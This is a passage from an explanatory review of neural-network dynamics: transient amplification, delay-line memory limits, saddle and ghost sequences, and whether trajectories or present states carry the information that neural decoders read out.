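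Suppose a brief input puts the network at (0, 1). Unit 2 decays as e^(−t) and drives unit 1 as it does so, which gives

r(t) = (6t e^(−t), e^(−t))

The length is e^(−t)√(1 + 36t²). It first dips by about 1.4%, because the state (0, 1) is not a growing direction. The state then turns towards directions that do grow, and the length rises to a peak of about 2.24 at t = 0.97. It falls below its starting value of 1 at about t = 2.8 and then decays towards zero. The criterion guarantees that some inputs grow immediately, and this example shows that others can grow after a short delay.

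The direction of the state changes as well. The input was entirely in unit 2, but at the peak the state is about (2.21, 0.38), some 80 degrees from where it started. A readout of unit 2 alone would only decay, while a readout of unit 1 would start at zero and grow to more than twice the size of the input. Bondanelli and Ostojic show that stable amplification always involves at least two directions, one for the input and another for the output, whereas in a normal network an input can fade along its own direction.

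They also show how to build such a pathway in a large network. They set the connectivity matrix to J = Δuvᵀ, where v is an input pattern and u is an output pattern, both of length 1 and orthogonal to each other. An input along v evokes a large transient along u if the strength Δ is greater than 2. The same matrix can store more pairs by adding a term for each, much as Hopfield's rule adds patterns. If the pairs are arranged randomly, a network of N units stays stable up to about N/Δ² pairs, so 1,000 units could hold about 111 pairs at Δ = 3 but only about 27 at Δ = 6.

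These pathways correct errors less well than Hopfield's network does. Noise in directions that the network doesn't amplify decays faster than the signal, but nothing makes the network settle on a single stored pattern, so if two inputs arrive together, both outputs appear. Bondanelli and Ostojic point out that this could be an advantage when a circuit has to represent several features at once.

### Chains inside recurrent circuits

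Even in a circuit with loops, like those in cortex, the one-way structure described for two units can exist between patterns of activity. This is possible even when every population is connected to every other. For example, in a circuit with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, the excitatory population might excite both with strength 3, while the inhibitory population inhibits both with strength 3. If r lists the excitatory activity first, both rows of the connection matrix are (3, −3).

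If both populations are equally active, excitation and inhibition cancel and the recurrent input is zero. If the excitatory population is one unit above rest and the inhibitory population is one unit below, their effects add and each population receives an input of 6. The difference between the populations therefore drives their sum with strength 6, and the sum drives nothing. These two patterns of activity act like the two units in the earlier chain. A small imbalance produces a large joint rise in activity that then dies away.

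Murphy and Miller named this mechanism balanced amplification in 2009. Bondanelli and Ostojic find that it requires an excitatory strength above roughly 1 when inhibition is at least as strong as excitation. *Cooperative coding of continuous variables in networks with sparsity constraint* reports the same strong link from a difference pattern to a sum pattern in a model with spike-frequency adaptation.

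*Active filtering*, a review of sensory cortex, stresses that balanced amplification is fast. The usual alternative is Hebbian amplification, in which neurons with similar preferences excite one another and so strengthen a pattern through positive feedback, as *Nonlinear transient amplification in recurrent neural networks with short-term plasticity* explains. To multiply a steady input by 6, this feedback must cancel five-sixths of the leak, so the activity also decays six times more slowly. Five time constants after the input ends, 43% of the response is left. The balanced circuit above also multiplies a steady difference by 6, but only 4% of its response is left after the same time. Fast decay suits a sensory circuit that has to follow a changing input, but it makes for a short memory.

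Goldman's *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) showed that a network can keep a memory by passing activity through a sequence of states, which challenged the view that persistent activity needs positive feedback. Suppose 20 units form a chain with connections of strength 1, and a brief input sets the first unit to 1. The unit k steps after the first then has activity t^k e^(−t)/k!, which peaks at t = k. The activity spreads out as it moves down the chain, and no single unit stays active for long, but a longer chain gives a longer memory.

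A readout that adds up all 20 units nevertheless stays almost constant at first, with an output of 0.997 at t = 10. The output drops to 0.47 by t = 20, when much of the activity has left the end of the chain, and to 0.02 by t = 30. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the chain holds a value almost perfectly for one second and loses about half of it by two seconds. It also adds up successive inputs during that time, so it works as a temporary integrator. In Goldman's account, networks can be tuned to integrate their inputs perfectly in this way.

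The chain must also be tuned, but errors have milder consequences than in a line attractor. If every connection is 1% too strong, the summed output is about 10% too high at t = 10. The error cannot keep growing, because activity only moves forward and eventually leaves the chain. However, the number of stages limits how long the memory lasts.

Goldman showed that recurrent networks can work in the same way. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are orthogonal patterns over all the units, the matrix v₂v₁ᵀ + v₃v₂ᵀ makes the first pattern drive the second and the second drive the third, even though connections between individual units may run in every direction. The Schur decomposition can find such chains in any connection matrix by rewriting it as orthogonal patterns with feedback onto themselves and one-way links between them. A network without these one-way links is called normal. Ritter and Chadwick (2026)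 contrast these functionally feedforward networks with attractor networks as models of working memory.

### How much survives the noise

*Memory traces in dynamical systems* (Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky, 2008) examined how much of the past a linear network can retain when every unit receives fresh noise at every step. It used Fisher information, which measures how much the probability of each network state changes when a past input changes slightly. In this setting, Fisher information is a signal-to-noise ratio for each past input. The sum of these ratios over all delays, in units of the ratio for a fresh input, is exactly 1 for every normal network, regardless of its size, and at most N for any network of N units.

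A single unit with a self-connection w between 0 and 1 shows where the limit of 1 comes from. After k steps, the power of an input's trace has fallen to w^(2k). Noise accumulates in the unit and decays at the same rate, so the total noise power is 1/(1 − w²) times that of one step. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore (1 − w²)w^(2k), which adds up to 1 over all delays for any w. At w = 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 for the latest input but less than a millionth for an input from ten steps ago. At w = 0.9, the older input still has a ratio of 0.023, but the latest has only 0.19. In a normal network, each orthogonal pattern behaves like such a unit, and the signal is divided among the patterns, so the total remains 1. Ganguli writes in *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory* that normal networks can only redistribute the signal-to-noise ratio over time.

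A delay line with connections of strength g can do better. By the time an input has moved k units along, its power is g^(2k), and the noise power is 1 + g² + … + g^(2k), because some noise entered at every stage. For 100 units the totals are:

| Connection strength g | Total memory of a 100-unit chain | Growth with the number of units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.6 | levels off |
| 1 | 5.2 | logarithmic |
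| 1.41 | 51 | proportional |

At a strength of 1, noise builds up along the chain while the signal stays the same. At 1.41, the signal's power doubles at each stage. The signal enters at the start and receives the full amplification, while most of the noise enters further along and receives less. Even the last unit therefore retains half the signal-to-noise ratio of a fresh input, so memory can grow in proportion to the size of the network.

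A real circuit couldn't use that chain of 100 units. The signal at the end would be about 800 trillion times larger than at the start, but neurons have a limited range of firing rates and each spike uses energy. Ganguli shows that if neurons work in their linear range and cannot exceed a maximum activity, total memory in a network of N neurons is limited to about √N. A chain whose layers become steadily wider can reach this limit. Each layer has more neurons to carry the signal than the one before, so the total signal grows even though no single neuron's activity does. In Ganguli's simulation, 135 such layers, with about 9,000 neurons in total, held a sequence for 135 steps, or 1.35 seconds at 10 milliseconds per step.

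By this standard, random reservoirs are poor memories. Ganguli calls the liquid state machine "too normal" and lists the memory of its 135 neurons as about one second, which is about as long as its synaptic time constants. This fits Maass and colleagues' finding that memory suffered when the synapses no longer changed with use. The reservoir is still useful because Maass and colleagues wanted a general-purpose circuit that mixes its inputs, which a delay line doesn't do.

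The √N limit depends on the assumption that neurons stay in their linear range. *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons* (2012) shows that a chain of nonlinear neurons can hold a sequence for a time almost proportional to N, because the nonlinearity removes some of the noise at each step. The same kind of error correction makes attractors reliable, but here it acts on a moving signal.

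Jaeger's limit of N assumes a linear readout. Ganguli and Sompolinsky, in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, show that a network can retain inputs from more than N steps ago if most of the inputs are zero. Recovering them requires a much more elaborate decoder than a weighted sum, one that searches for the input sequence with the smallest total size that could have produced the current state. The method needs low noise and works well when the connection matrix is close to a random rotation, which makes the traces of different inputs as unlike one another as possible. More recently, Qin and Sharpee, in *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks Through Fisher Information Diffusion*, used Fisher information to follow how a dynamic memory spreads between interacting populations.

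### When the memory must not fade

All of these memories are temporary. A delay line loses an input after N steps, and an amplified trace eventually decays. *Persistent Memory in Single Node Delay-Coupled Reservoir Computing* points out that systems with fading memory therefore fail at tasks that require holding an item for an arbitrary length of time. A program that reads text, for example, may have to keep track of an open bracket for thousands of characters.

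Trained feedback lets a network hold a memory that would otherwise fade. Enel and colleagues describe a network by Pascanu and Jaeger that predicted the next character in a sequence whose rules changed with how deeply the brackets were nested. Six of its output units learned to switch on and stay on as brackets opened, and they fed their activity back into the reservoir. Each combination of active units created a different attractor for the reservoir, so the network could keep track of up to six levels of nesting while processing new characters.

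Enel and colleagues used the same idea in a 1,000-unit reservoir that performed a task designed for monkeys, in which they had to find the one rewarded target among four and then choose it repeatedly. The reservoir could do this with fading memory alone, but it was more robust when one extra neuron, trained to signal whether the network was searching or repeating, fed back into it. *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits* proves that suitable feedback from a few trained neurons could, in theory, let a generic circuit simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

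Feedback of this kind gives the network a small set of attractors, and the transient activity around each one still carries information about recent inputs. The network's memory is no longer purely fading, because the same recent inputs can leave it in different states depending on which attractor a much earlier input put it in.

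## Can a network pass through recognisable states without stopping in any?

Hopfield's network keeps a pattern by stopping at it, while activity in a delay line or a random reservoir never stops or stays near one pattern for long. In other networks, activity slows down near one pattern, stays there long enough for a readout to recognise it, and then moves on to another. Researchers call these long but temporary states metastable, and several mechanisms can produce them.

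### Winners that take turns

When units inhibit each other equally, the strongest one silences the rest and stays active. In 2001 Rabinovich and colleagues proposed that unequal inhibition would make the units take turns instead, because each winner can be weak against one particular rival. They called this winnerless competition. Rabinovich, Huerta and colleagues (2008), in *Transient Cognitive Dynamics, Metastability, and Decision Making*, extended the idea to sequences of thoughts and decisions. One of their models uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species:

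dA_i/dt = A_i(1 − A_i − Σ ρ_ij A_j)

Here A_i is the activity of unit i, which cannot be negative, and ρ_ij is the strength with which unit j inhibits it.

In an example network of three units, unit 1 inhibits unit 2 with strength 0.5 and unit 3 with strength 2. Similarly, unit 2 inhibits unit 3 weakly and unit 1 strongly, and unit 3 inhibits unit 1 weakly and unit 2 strongly. When unit 1 is active at level 1 and the others are almost silent, the growth rate of unit 2 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so any trace of activity in it grows. The growth rate of unit 3 is 1 − 2 = −1, so its activity shrinks. Once unit 2 is active enough, its strong inhibition silences unit 1. Unit 3 then replaces unit 2 in the same way, so the units dominate in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 and so on.

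Each state with one active unit is a saddle. In this example its Jacobian has eigenvalues of −1, −1 and 0.5, so activity arrives along two directions and leaves along the third. Mathematicians call the path from one saddle to the next a heteroclinic connection. For a whole chain to attract nearby trajectories, the contraction at the saddles must outweigh the expansion, as it does here by 1 to 0.5. Rabinovich and colleagues call the resulting bundle of trajectories a stable heteroclinic channel.

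The time spent at a saddle depends on how long the next winner takes to grow. If noise keeps the silent units at a level of about η, unit 2 grows as ηe^(0.5t) and takes over after roughly 2 ln(1/η), which is about 14 time units when η is one thousandth and about 28 when it is one millionth. In general, the stay lasts about (1/λ) ln(1/η), where λ is the positive eigenvalue. A little noise therefore keeps the sequence going at a regular pace. Without any noise, each stay would be about twice as long as the one before, because a unit that has just lost decays twice as fast as it later recovers. After ten switches the network would be about a thousand times slower.

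Rabinovich and colleagues ran ten simulations of a network with 20 such states, each from a different random starting point. The order and timing of the switches were nearly the same in every run. A readout could decode progress through the sequence from the current winner, and the identity of the input from the order of winners. In the three-unit example, an input that swapped the weak and strong connections would reverse the order to 1, 3, 2.

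These sequences need special conditions, however. In most systems, a trajectory that runs exactly from one saddle to another is exceptional, and a small change to the equations usually breaks the connection. The Lotka–Volterra equations preserve it because each unit's rate of change has the unit's own activity as a factor, so a unit at exactly zero stays there. Ashwin, Fadera and Postlethwaite (2024), in *Network attractors and nonlinear dynamics of neural computation*, point out that realistic models usually meet such conditions only approximately. If the departure is small, activity can still pass close to each saddle in turn.

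### What a vanished state leaves behind

Activity can also slow down where there is no fixed point at all. Like a broken line or ring attractor, a single stable state can leave a ghost behind when it disappears. The standard example has one variable:

dx/dt = m + x²

If m is negative, there is a stable point at −√(−m) and an unstable one at √(−m). As m rises, the two points move together, and at zero they merge. Once m is positive there is no fixed point and x always increases, but near x = 0 its speed is only about m. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2023), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, calculate the passage time by integrating 1/(m + x²). From far on the left to far on the right it comes to

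π/√m

This is about 31 time units at m = 0.01 and 314 at m = 0.0001. The variable spends half of that time between −√m and √m.

The self-exciting unit described earlier also has a ghost, just above the input at which its lower stable point vanishes. The unit takes about 33 time units to climb from its old resting level to zero when the input is 0.01 above this critical value, and about 370 when the input is only 0.0001 above it.

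Ghosts and saddles both slow activity down, but they affect nearby trajectories differently. Near the ghost in the equation above, the slope of the right-hand side is 2x, so trajectories draw together as they approach zero and spread apart after passing it. Near a saddle, trajectories spread apart along the unstable direction the whole time. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, used this difference to write a program that detects ghosts. It finds the slowest points of a simulated trajectory, checks that the trajectory leaves their neighbourhood, and checks whether an eigenvalue of the Jacobian changes from negative to positive along the way. The program found known ghosts in several models. It correctly found none in a predator–prey model that slows down near saddles or in a neuron model that slows down because one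 of its variables is slow. Koch and Nandan have not proved that every ghost shows this change of sign, and they note that ghosts have no generally accepted definition.

Ghosts can also form sequences, called ghost channels, in which the flow out of one ghost leads into the next. If the last ghost leads back to the first, the sequence is a ghost cycle. Koch and Nandan simulated a random network of 12 genes, each tuned close to the point where its active state disappears. In 300 sampled trajectories, they found more ghosts than genes. From some starting points, activity ended up cycling through three ghosts, and from another it passed two ghosts and then stopped at a stable state. Activity leaving some ghosts could go to different successors, depending on exactly where it had entered.

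### Attractors that wear out

Fatigue can also keep a network moving from one state to the next. Gros (2007), in *Neural networks with transient state dynamics*, started from an ordinary attractor network, in which the units in a group excite each other and suppress the units outside it. Gros then gave each unit a slow fatigue variable, a store that runs down while the unit is active and refills while it is silent. As the stores of the active group run down, its members excite each other less and can no longer suppress the rest, so another group takes over. In a network of seven units numbered from 0, the active group changed from 4, 5 and 6 to 1, 2 and 3, then to 0 and 6, and then to 1, 2, 4 and 5. Networks with several thousand units behaved the same way.

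Gros uses the terms "attractor ruins" and "attractor relics" for the places where activity pauses. They are not saddles, because the network has no fixed points once its state includes the fatigue variables. Some store is always running down or filling up. If the stores run down more slowly, the pauses get longer, and in the limit the original attractors return. The spike-frequency adaptation described earlier is a biological version of this mechanism. With this mechanism, a recording of activity alone does not capture the full state, because the same group may be active at two moments but fresh at one and about to give way at the other.

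Gros (2009), in *Cognitive computation with autonomously active neural networks*, adds that such a network is most sensitive to input while it is switching. Many units then compete to join the next group, and a weak signal can change which ones join. The input influences a sequence that the network would produce even without it.

Chaotic itinerancy, which Kaneko and Tsuda reviewed in 2003, is related to saddle sequences but less orderly. Activity wanders chaotically until it comes near an attractor ruin, moves more simply and regularly for a while, and then escapes. Because chaos magnifies tiny differences, two runs may visit the ruins in different orders. Rabinovich and colleagues want to explain behaviour that people can repeat, so they prefer saddle sequences.

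### When does a passing state count as a symbol?

A slow stretch of activity is not necessarily a meaningful unit. In *From continuous dynamics to symbols* (1997), Jaeger asked what in the brain's continuous activity could correspond to a recognisable event such as blinking or saying "sun". He called such a thing a dynamical symbol, and required that an observer be able to tell from the activity itself when the event begins and ends and what kind of event it is.

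By this standard, it isn't enough to divide the state space into regions and name the one that activity is in, because the observer chose the boundaries. A stable point is a real property of the system, but activity that reaches it never leaves unless something disturbs it, and few features distinguish one stable point from another. Chaotic attractors have many distinguishing features, but Jaeger doubted that activity in a noisy brain under constant input would ever have time to settle on one.

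Jaeger proposed "transient attractors" instead, which are regions where trajectories approach each other for a while. The example uses polar coordinates, with an angle φ and a radius r:

dφ/dt = 1, dr/dt = r(1 − r) sin φ

All trajectories move towards the circle of radius 1 over the upper half of each turn, where sin φ is positive, and away from it over the lower half. Two trajectories that start a turn at radii of 0.5 and 0.8 reach about 0.88 and 0.97 halfway round, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to less than 0.09, then returns to 0.3 by the end of the turn. While the gap is shrinking, an observer who knows roughly where activity is now can predict more precisely where it will be next, and Jaeger took this gain in predictability as the mark of a transient attractor.

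Jaeger's definition of a transient attractor covers the approach to a ghost, but it is too broad. In a network whose activity simply decays to rest, trajectories approach each other everywhere, so the whole state space would count as one transient attractor. Jaeger called the formal definition "to some degree arbitrary" and deliberately did not address what a symbol means.

### The case for computing with transients

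In *Biological computations*, Koch and colleagues argue that living systems need states of this temporary kind. The argument has five steps:

1. A cell or an animal has to respond while its inputs are still arriving and changing. It cannot wait for a complete input, as a conventional computer program can.
2. A system with two stable states stays locked after its first input, like the cell-steering switch described earlier. The signal there is a growth factor called EGF, which switches the cell's receptors on.
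3. Changing inputs keep moving the stable states, so a list of those states doesn't describe what the system is doing.
4. Real-time computation therefore needs transients, and these must be slow enough to hold a memory but easy enough to leave when a new input comes.
5. Chaotic itinerancy requires chaos, which many living systems don't show, and saddle sequences become unreliable in moderate noise. Ghosts have neither problem, so they could be a basic unit of natural computation.

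Their main evidence comes from single cells. In *Cells use molecular working memory to navigate in changing chemoattractant fields* (2022), Nandan, Das and colleagues exposed human breast cancer cells for an hour to EGF that was more concentrated on one side. The receptors on that side became more active, which gave the cell a front and a back. The researchers then washed the EGF away, which took about five minutes. The uneven receptor activity lasted about another 40 minutes on average, then dropped quickly. When they also added a drug that blocks the receptors' own activity, the pattern decayed straight away.

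In their model, the memory comes from a ghost of the state in which the receptors on one side are active. A simulated cell kept its direction through a short gap in the signal and turned round quickly when a new signal came from the opposite side. The experiment fits this account well, because a ghost produces a pause followed by a fast drop, while ordinary slow decay would be gradual from the start. It shows that a living system can hold a memory in a transient. But the system is a set of molecules in a cell membrane, so the result supports a claim about networks of neurons only indirectly.

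### Inputs can move a network between attractors

The second step is the weakest. Koch and colleagues illustrate attractor computing with a turnstile, which a coin unlocks and a push locks again. It never stays locked as long as people keep paying and walking through. The receptor model gets stuck because its only input is more EGF, which can switch the receptors on but not off.

The self-exciting unit works like the turnstile. An input of 1 that lasts about 2.3 time units moves it from the lower stable state to the upper one, and an input of −1 moves it back. It can follow a stream of such pulses indefinitely, resting in an attractor between them. Ashwin and colleagues describe larger networks of this type, which they call excitable. Each possible switch between stable states has a threshold, the smallest push that causes it. If the thresholds are higher than the noise but lower than the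 inputs, the inputs switch the network and the noise usually doesn't. Ashwin and Postlethwaite have shown that such a network can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, though noise will cause a wrong switch if the network runs for long enough.

Real-time computation therefore requires states that inputs can easily change, but those states need not be unstable. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) examines networks trained to report whether two cues separated by a delay match. The networks remember the first cue by moving to a different stable state. This state has to be stable enough to last through the delay but weak enough for the next cue to dislodge it. Meeting both requirements looks like a tuning problem of its own for attractor networks.

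The third step depends on how fast the input changes compared with the network. If it changes much more slowly, activity stays close to the moving stable state, which remains a good description. If it changes as fast as the network does, activity never catches up. Jaeger had made the same point in 1997 and considered fast input the normal case for brain circuits. Even with fast input, the current stable states help determine which way activity moves. The cells in the EGF experiment also have an ordinary attractor, the resting state they return to when the memory ends.

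### Noise and tuning

The claim that saddles fail in noise comes from simulations in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles*. Koch and colleagues found that the time trajectories spent near a single ghost hardly changed over a hundredfold range of noise, while the time near a single saddle fell steadily. They then compared a channel of saddles with a channel of ghosts, and only the ghost channel kept trajectories together as noise increased.

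Koch and colleagues constructed both channels by hand, however, by dividing a plane into regions and choosing the flow in each. A saddle in the plane has an exit on either side, and noise can push activity out of the wrong one. Around the ghosts, they chose a flow that funnelled activity in from three directions. The Lotka–Volterra model has no such wrong exit, because activity cannot be negative. When they simulated a cycle of three saddles in that model, keeping activity from going below zero, noise still made the trajectories stray further from the path. It also shortened the time spent near each saddle, until the network spent most of its time switching. The ghost cycle kept nearly the same period over a wide range of noise. The results are good evidence that ghosts give steadier timing under noise, but they don't show that every saddle sequence loses its order in moderate noise.

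Ghosts have a different weakness. They produce long pauses only when a parameter is very close to its critical value. At m = 0.0001 the passage takes 314 time units. If m rises by another 0.0001, it takes only 222, and if m falls by the same amount, activity coming from the left never gets through. Koch and Nandan detected ghosts over a wide range of parameters in a model of two coupled neurons, but the pauses were long only near the critical point. They also concede that it may be unrealistic to assume that every gene in a network is close to such a point.

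The cell model has the same sensitivity. In simulations by Nandan and colleagues, a receptor concentration above the critical range locked the cell permanently into its first direction, and with a concentration below it the cell did not respond to the signal. In 20 cells, the measured memories lasted from 4 to 159 minutes. If the cells differed only in their distance from the critical value, the π/√m rule would imply that this distance varied about 1,600-fold.

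The same rule makes long delays hard for artificial networks to learn. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, show that a network that uses a ghost to wait for a time T needs m proportional to 1/T². Longer delays therefore require smaller learning steps, because too large a step can move m to a region where training no longer improves it.

Switching by fatigue is less sensitive to error. The length of a pause in Gros's networks is roughly proportional to the time the stores take to run down, so a 10% error in that time changes the pause by about 10%. But the stores then largely determine when the network moves on, and the input mainly affects which state it moves to.

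## When is the trajectory itself the representation?

When a network passes through a series of recognisable states, decoding its activity may require the whole series or just one well-chosen moment. Calling a trajectory a representation can mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

In a time-varying code, the activity at each moment fully encodes a variable's value, but the pattern that encodes it changes, so the decoder has to change too. Suppose a variable s is either 1 or −1, and two units have the activity (s, 0) at one step and (0, s) at the next. A decoder that reads only unit 1 can recover s at the first step but not at the second. Activity moving down Goldman's chain of units encodes information in this way.

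In an accumulated code, the message depends on which states the network has visited, or how often. To report how many times the network has passed through state A, a reader has to count the visits, but their order doesn't matter.

In an order code, the order of the states carries the information, so A followed by B means something different from B followed by A. This is the only case in which decoding the activity requires the trajectory itself, not just the individual states.

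### Two paths to the same place

Suppose a network of two units has the states A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), and its inputs are strong enough to set the state at every step regardless of earlier states. One series of inputs produces the path A, B, C and another produces B, A, C. Both paths end at C and average (⅔, ⅔) over the three steps, so neither the endpoint nor the average distinguishes them. A readout that weights the time steps differently can. For example, subtracting unit 1's activity at the second step from its activity at the first gives 1 for A, B, C and −1 for B, A, C.

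A network whose inputs don't change could not produce both paths. Its update rule would give each state only one successor, but A leads to B on one path and to C on the other.

With just these two paths, a reader with a clock could tell them apart from the first step alone. Adding the paths A, A, C and B, B, C prevents this. An A at the first step could now belong to A, A, C or to A, B, C, so a reader that has to report a change from A to B must compare two steps. If the reader has no clock, it is enough for the two paths to follow the same cycle in opposite directions. In the winnerless network described earlier, the units dominate in the order 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2, depending on the input. An observer needs to see two successive winners to tell the direction, because the winner at a single random moment gives no information about it.

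### Does the present state make the path redundant?

In a deterministic network without input, the next state depends only on the present one, x(n+1) = F(x(n)), so applying F repeatedly gives the entire future. Two copies of the network in the same state will therefore behave identically from then on, however they got there. This suggests that knowing the path can never add anything to knowing the present state.

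This is correct, and in networks with inputs, the present state and later inputs together determine what happens next. Once the two-unit network is at C, it will respond to any later input the same way whichever path it took. But the argument covers only the network's future, and it assumes that the reader has access to the full state.

Different pasts can lead to the same state, so the current state may not reveal the path that led to it. In continuous time without input, two different states never merge completely, and a perfect measurement could recover where the activity started. In practice, the difference soon becomes smaller than the noise, but a downstream reader may have responded to it before then. For example, a reader could have a single unit that halves its own activity at every step and then adds the current activity of the network's unit 1. Over the path A, B, C, the reader's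 activity is 1, 0.5 and 1.25. Over B, A, C, it is 0, 1 and 1.5. The reader ends in different states even though the network ends in C both times. Without this decay, the reader's activity would end at 2 both times, so an ordinary leak is enough to make a reader sensitive to order.

A defender of the argument can reply that, if we count the network and the reader as one system, the reader's activity is also part of the present state. That is true, so nobody can refute the argument in general. But the order must have reached the reader through the path, because the network's endpoint doesn't contain it.

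Most brain recordings capture only part of the network's state. The recent path of a few recorded units can substitute for the unrecorded ones, just as two photographs in quick succession reveal a pendulum's velocity. An apparent order code in a partial recording may therefore disappear when experimenters record more of the system. Andrews (2001), in *The Processing & Recognition of Symbol Sequences*, proposed that learning a language is formally equivalent to reconstructing a hidden state in this way, with the learner recovering the state space of a hidden dynamical system from a sequence of symbols.

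Some strong statements of the trajectory view describe computations that require only the network's present state. In *Complexity without chaos*, Laje and Buonomano (2012) describe a framework in which computation comes from the path through state space, not from arriving at any one location. They started with chaotic networks of 800 units, in which small differences grew about 1,200-fold per second, and trained each network to reproduce two seconds of its own original response to a brief input. From random starting states, the trained responses had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original. In a related test, a linear readout of the network's present state could learn to produce a pulse five seconds after the input.

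That readout receives only the current activity, which is enough to determine the time because each moment of the trajectory has its own pattern. The trajectory explains how the network keeps time, but the readout uses a time-varying code.

### Sentences as paths

Language seems a natural place for an order code, since "boy chases dog" and "dog chases boy" contain the same words. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) objected to models that represent order spatially, with the first item in the first slot and so on. Such a model needs a buffer to hold the input and a way to determine when to examine it, and the buffer sets a rigid limit on sequence length. Elman's alternative, the simple recurrent network, receives one word at a time together with a copy of its previous hidden activity, and learns to predict the next word.

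*Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) describes a network trained on 10,000 short sentences made from 29 nouns and verbs. The code for each word contained no information about its type, but the hidden states for nouns ended up far from those for verbs, and animate nouns were grouped separately from inanimate ones. Elman concluded that a word is better understood as an operator that moves the network to a new state than as an object the network stores and manipulates. A second network, with 70 hidden units, was trained on sentences with relative clauses. After "boys who Mary chases", it correctly predicted a plural verb. When Elman plotted the path of its hidden activity through each sentence, a plural subject shifted the path along one direction, and sentences with several embedded clauses looked somewhat like spirals. On this view, a grammatical construction is a trajectory through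 state space.

Elman's network makes each prediction from its current hidden state alone, so that state must contain whatever the prediction needs from the earlier words. Elman found that the hidden state for a noun used as a subject differs slightly from the state for the same noun used as an object, and that the difference has the same direction for all nouns. The position of the hidden state therefore encodes information about word order. The paths between states are useful to someone studying the network, but its output layer doesn't use them.

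In Elman's results, the paths for "boy hears boy" and "boys hear boy" differ until the verb and then coincide, because whether the subject was singular or plural no longer helps predict what follows. A decoder would therefore need the earlier states as well as the last one to tell whether one boy or several did the hearing. Elman's plot shows only one direction of the 70-dimensional space, however, so a faint trace of the subject's number might survive in other directions. Training on a task that required the number for longer would also favor keeping it.

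### Testing which code a network has

An analyst with recordings of many runs can fit several decoders and compare them. One decoder might have to work at every moment with the same weights. Another approach fits separate weights for each moment. A third decoder gets the average over the whole period, and a fourth gets every time step in its place. In clear-cut cases, the results should look like this:

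| How the network carries the message | Same decoder at every moment | Separate decoder for each moment | Average over the period | All time steps in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled state | works | works | works | works |
| Time-varying code | may fail | works | may fail | works |
| Accumulated code | fails | works partly at best | works | works |
| Order code | fails | works partly at best | fails | works |

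The usual test for a time-varying code is cross-temporal decoding, also called temporal generalisation. The analyst trains a decoder on activity at one time and tests it at another, as the tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) explains. Doing this for every pair of times gives a square grid of scores. The diagonal, where the training and testing times are the same, shows when the information is present, and the rest of the grid shows whether the same pattern carries it at other times. A stable pattern produces a square block of high scores, while a changing pattern produces a narrow band along the diagonal. Low scores off the diagonal mean that the pattern has changed only if decoding works on the diagonal at both times, a condition that *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* includes in its account of the method. Otherwise the information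 may be absent at one of those times.

The arithmetic behind the grid is simple. Suppose the activity at time t is s·p(t) plus noise that is equally strong in all directions, where s is 1 or −1 and p(t) is the pattern that carries it. The best linear decoder for time t then uses p(t) as its weights. At another time t′, the signal in its output is

s p(t)·p(t′)

The decoder performs at chance if the two patterns are orthogonal and below chance if they point in opposite directions.

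A fixed decoder may exist even when a cross-temporal test fails. With the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), a decoder trained at either time fails at the other, but the sum of the two units gives s both times. The summed readout of Goldman's chain works for the same reason. With (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no fixed linear decoder can work, because the same activity corresponds to opposite values of s at the two times. Analysts therefore also need to fit a single decoder to all times together before concluding that a reader would have to change its weights.

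In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) applied cross-temporal decoding to the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 21 people as they listened to two hours of stories. The phonetic features of a speech sound could be decoded for about 300 milliseconds, but any one pattern of activity was informative for only about 80. The sounds lasted 78 milliseconds on average, so the information about one sound had largely moved to a new pattern by the time the next sound arrived. This would let the brain hold several sounds at once without mixing them up. The signal was weak, with typical accuracies of 51–52% where chance was 50%, but each participant heard more than 50,000 speech sounds.

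The pattern also showed how long ago a sound had begun. Reconstructed and true times correlated at 0.87, which makes it possible in principle to distinguish "pets" from "pest". Activity at a single moment contains this information about the order of the sounds, so it is not an order code in the sense used here.

*Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from speech sounds to grammar and meaning. Phonetic features were decodable for 184 milliseconds, and each pattern lasted 64 milliseconds. Operations that build sentence structure were decodable for 1,392 milliseconds, and each pattern lasted 720 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that patterns change at every level, and more slowly at higher ones. Their figures for the current state of the sentence structure fit this less well, because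 a single pattern lasted 1,600 milliseconds, longer than the 1,250 milliseconds for which the feature was decodable.

Activity can also move while its code stays the same. *Delay activity dynamics* (Cueva, Marcos and colleagues) tested for movement by decoding time from monkeys' neurons. If a classifier cannot tell two moments apart, activity has probably stayed in the same place. In a task with a 1.5-second delay, the classifier was nearly perfect for the first half-second and then close to chance, although the expected reward remained decodable. In another task, with delays of three or six seconds, it could distinguish moments more than a second apart. Slow movement can therefore look like a fixed point in a short recording. Most of this movement was a gradual rise or fall in firing rates, which allows a readout learned at one time to work at others.

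An analyst can test whether order matters by randomly shuffling the time steps within each run and refitting the decoder that sees the whole period. The shuffle has to differ between runs, since a decoder could adapt to a fixed one. If the decoder does as well as before, the order was unnecessary.

A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a time-varying code can fail the shuffle test too. Suppose a unit encodes a message s, either 1 or −1, with activity s at the first step and −s at the second. Before shuffling, either step alone reveals s. After shuffling, every run contains a 1 and a −1 in random order, so s can't be recovered. The drop suggests an order code only if no single-moment decoder did as well on the original data as the decoder that sees the whole period. Even then, the whole-period decoder can average out noise, so simulated runs of a time-varying code with the same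 noise make a useful baseline.

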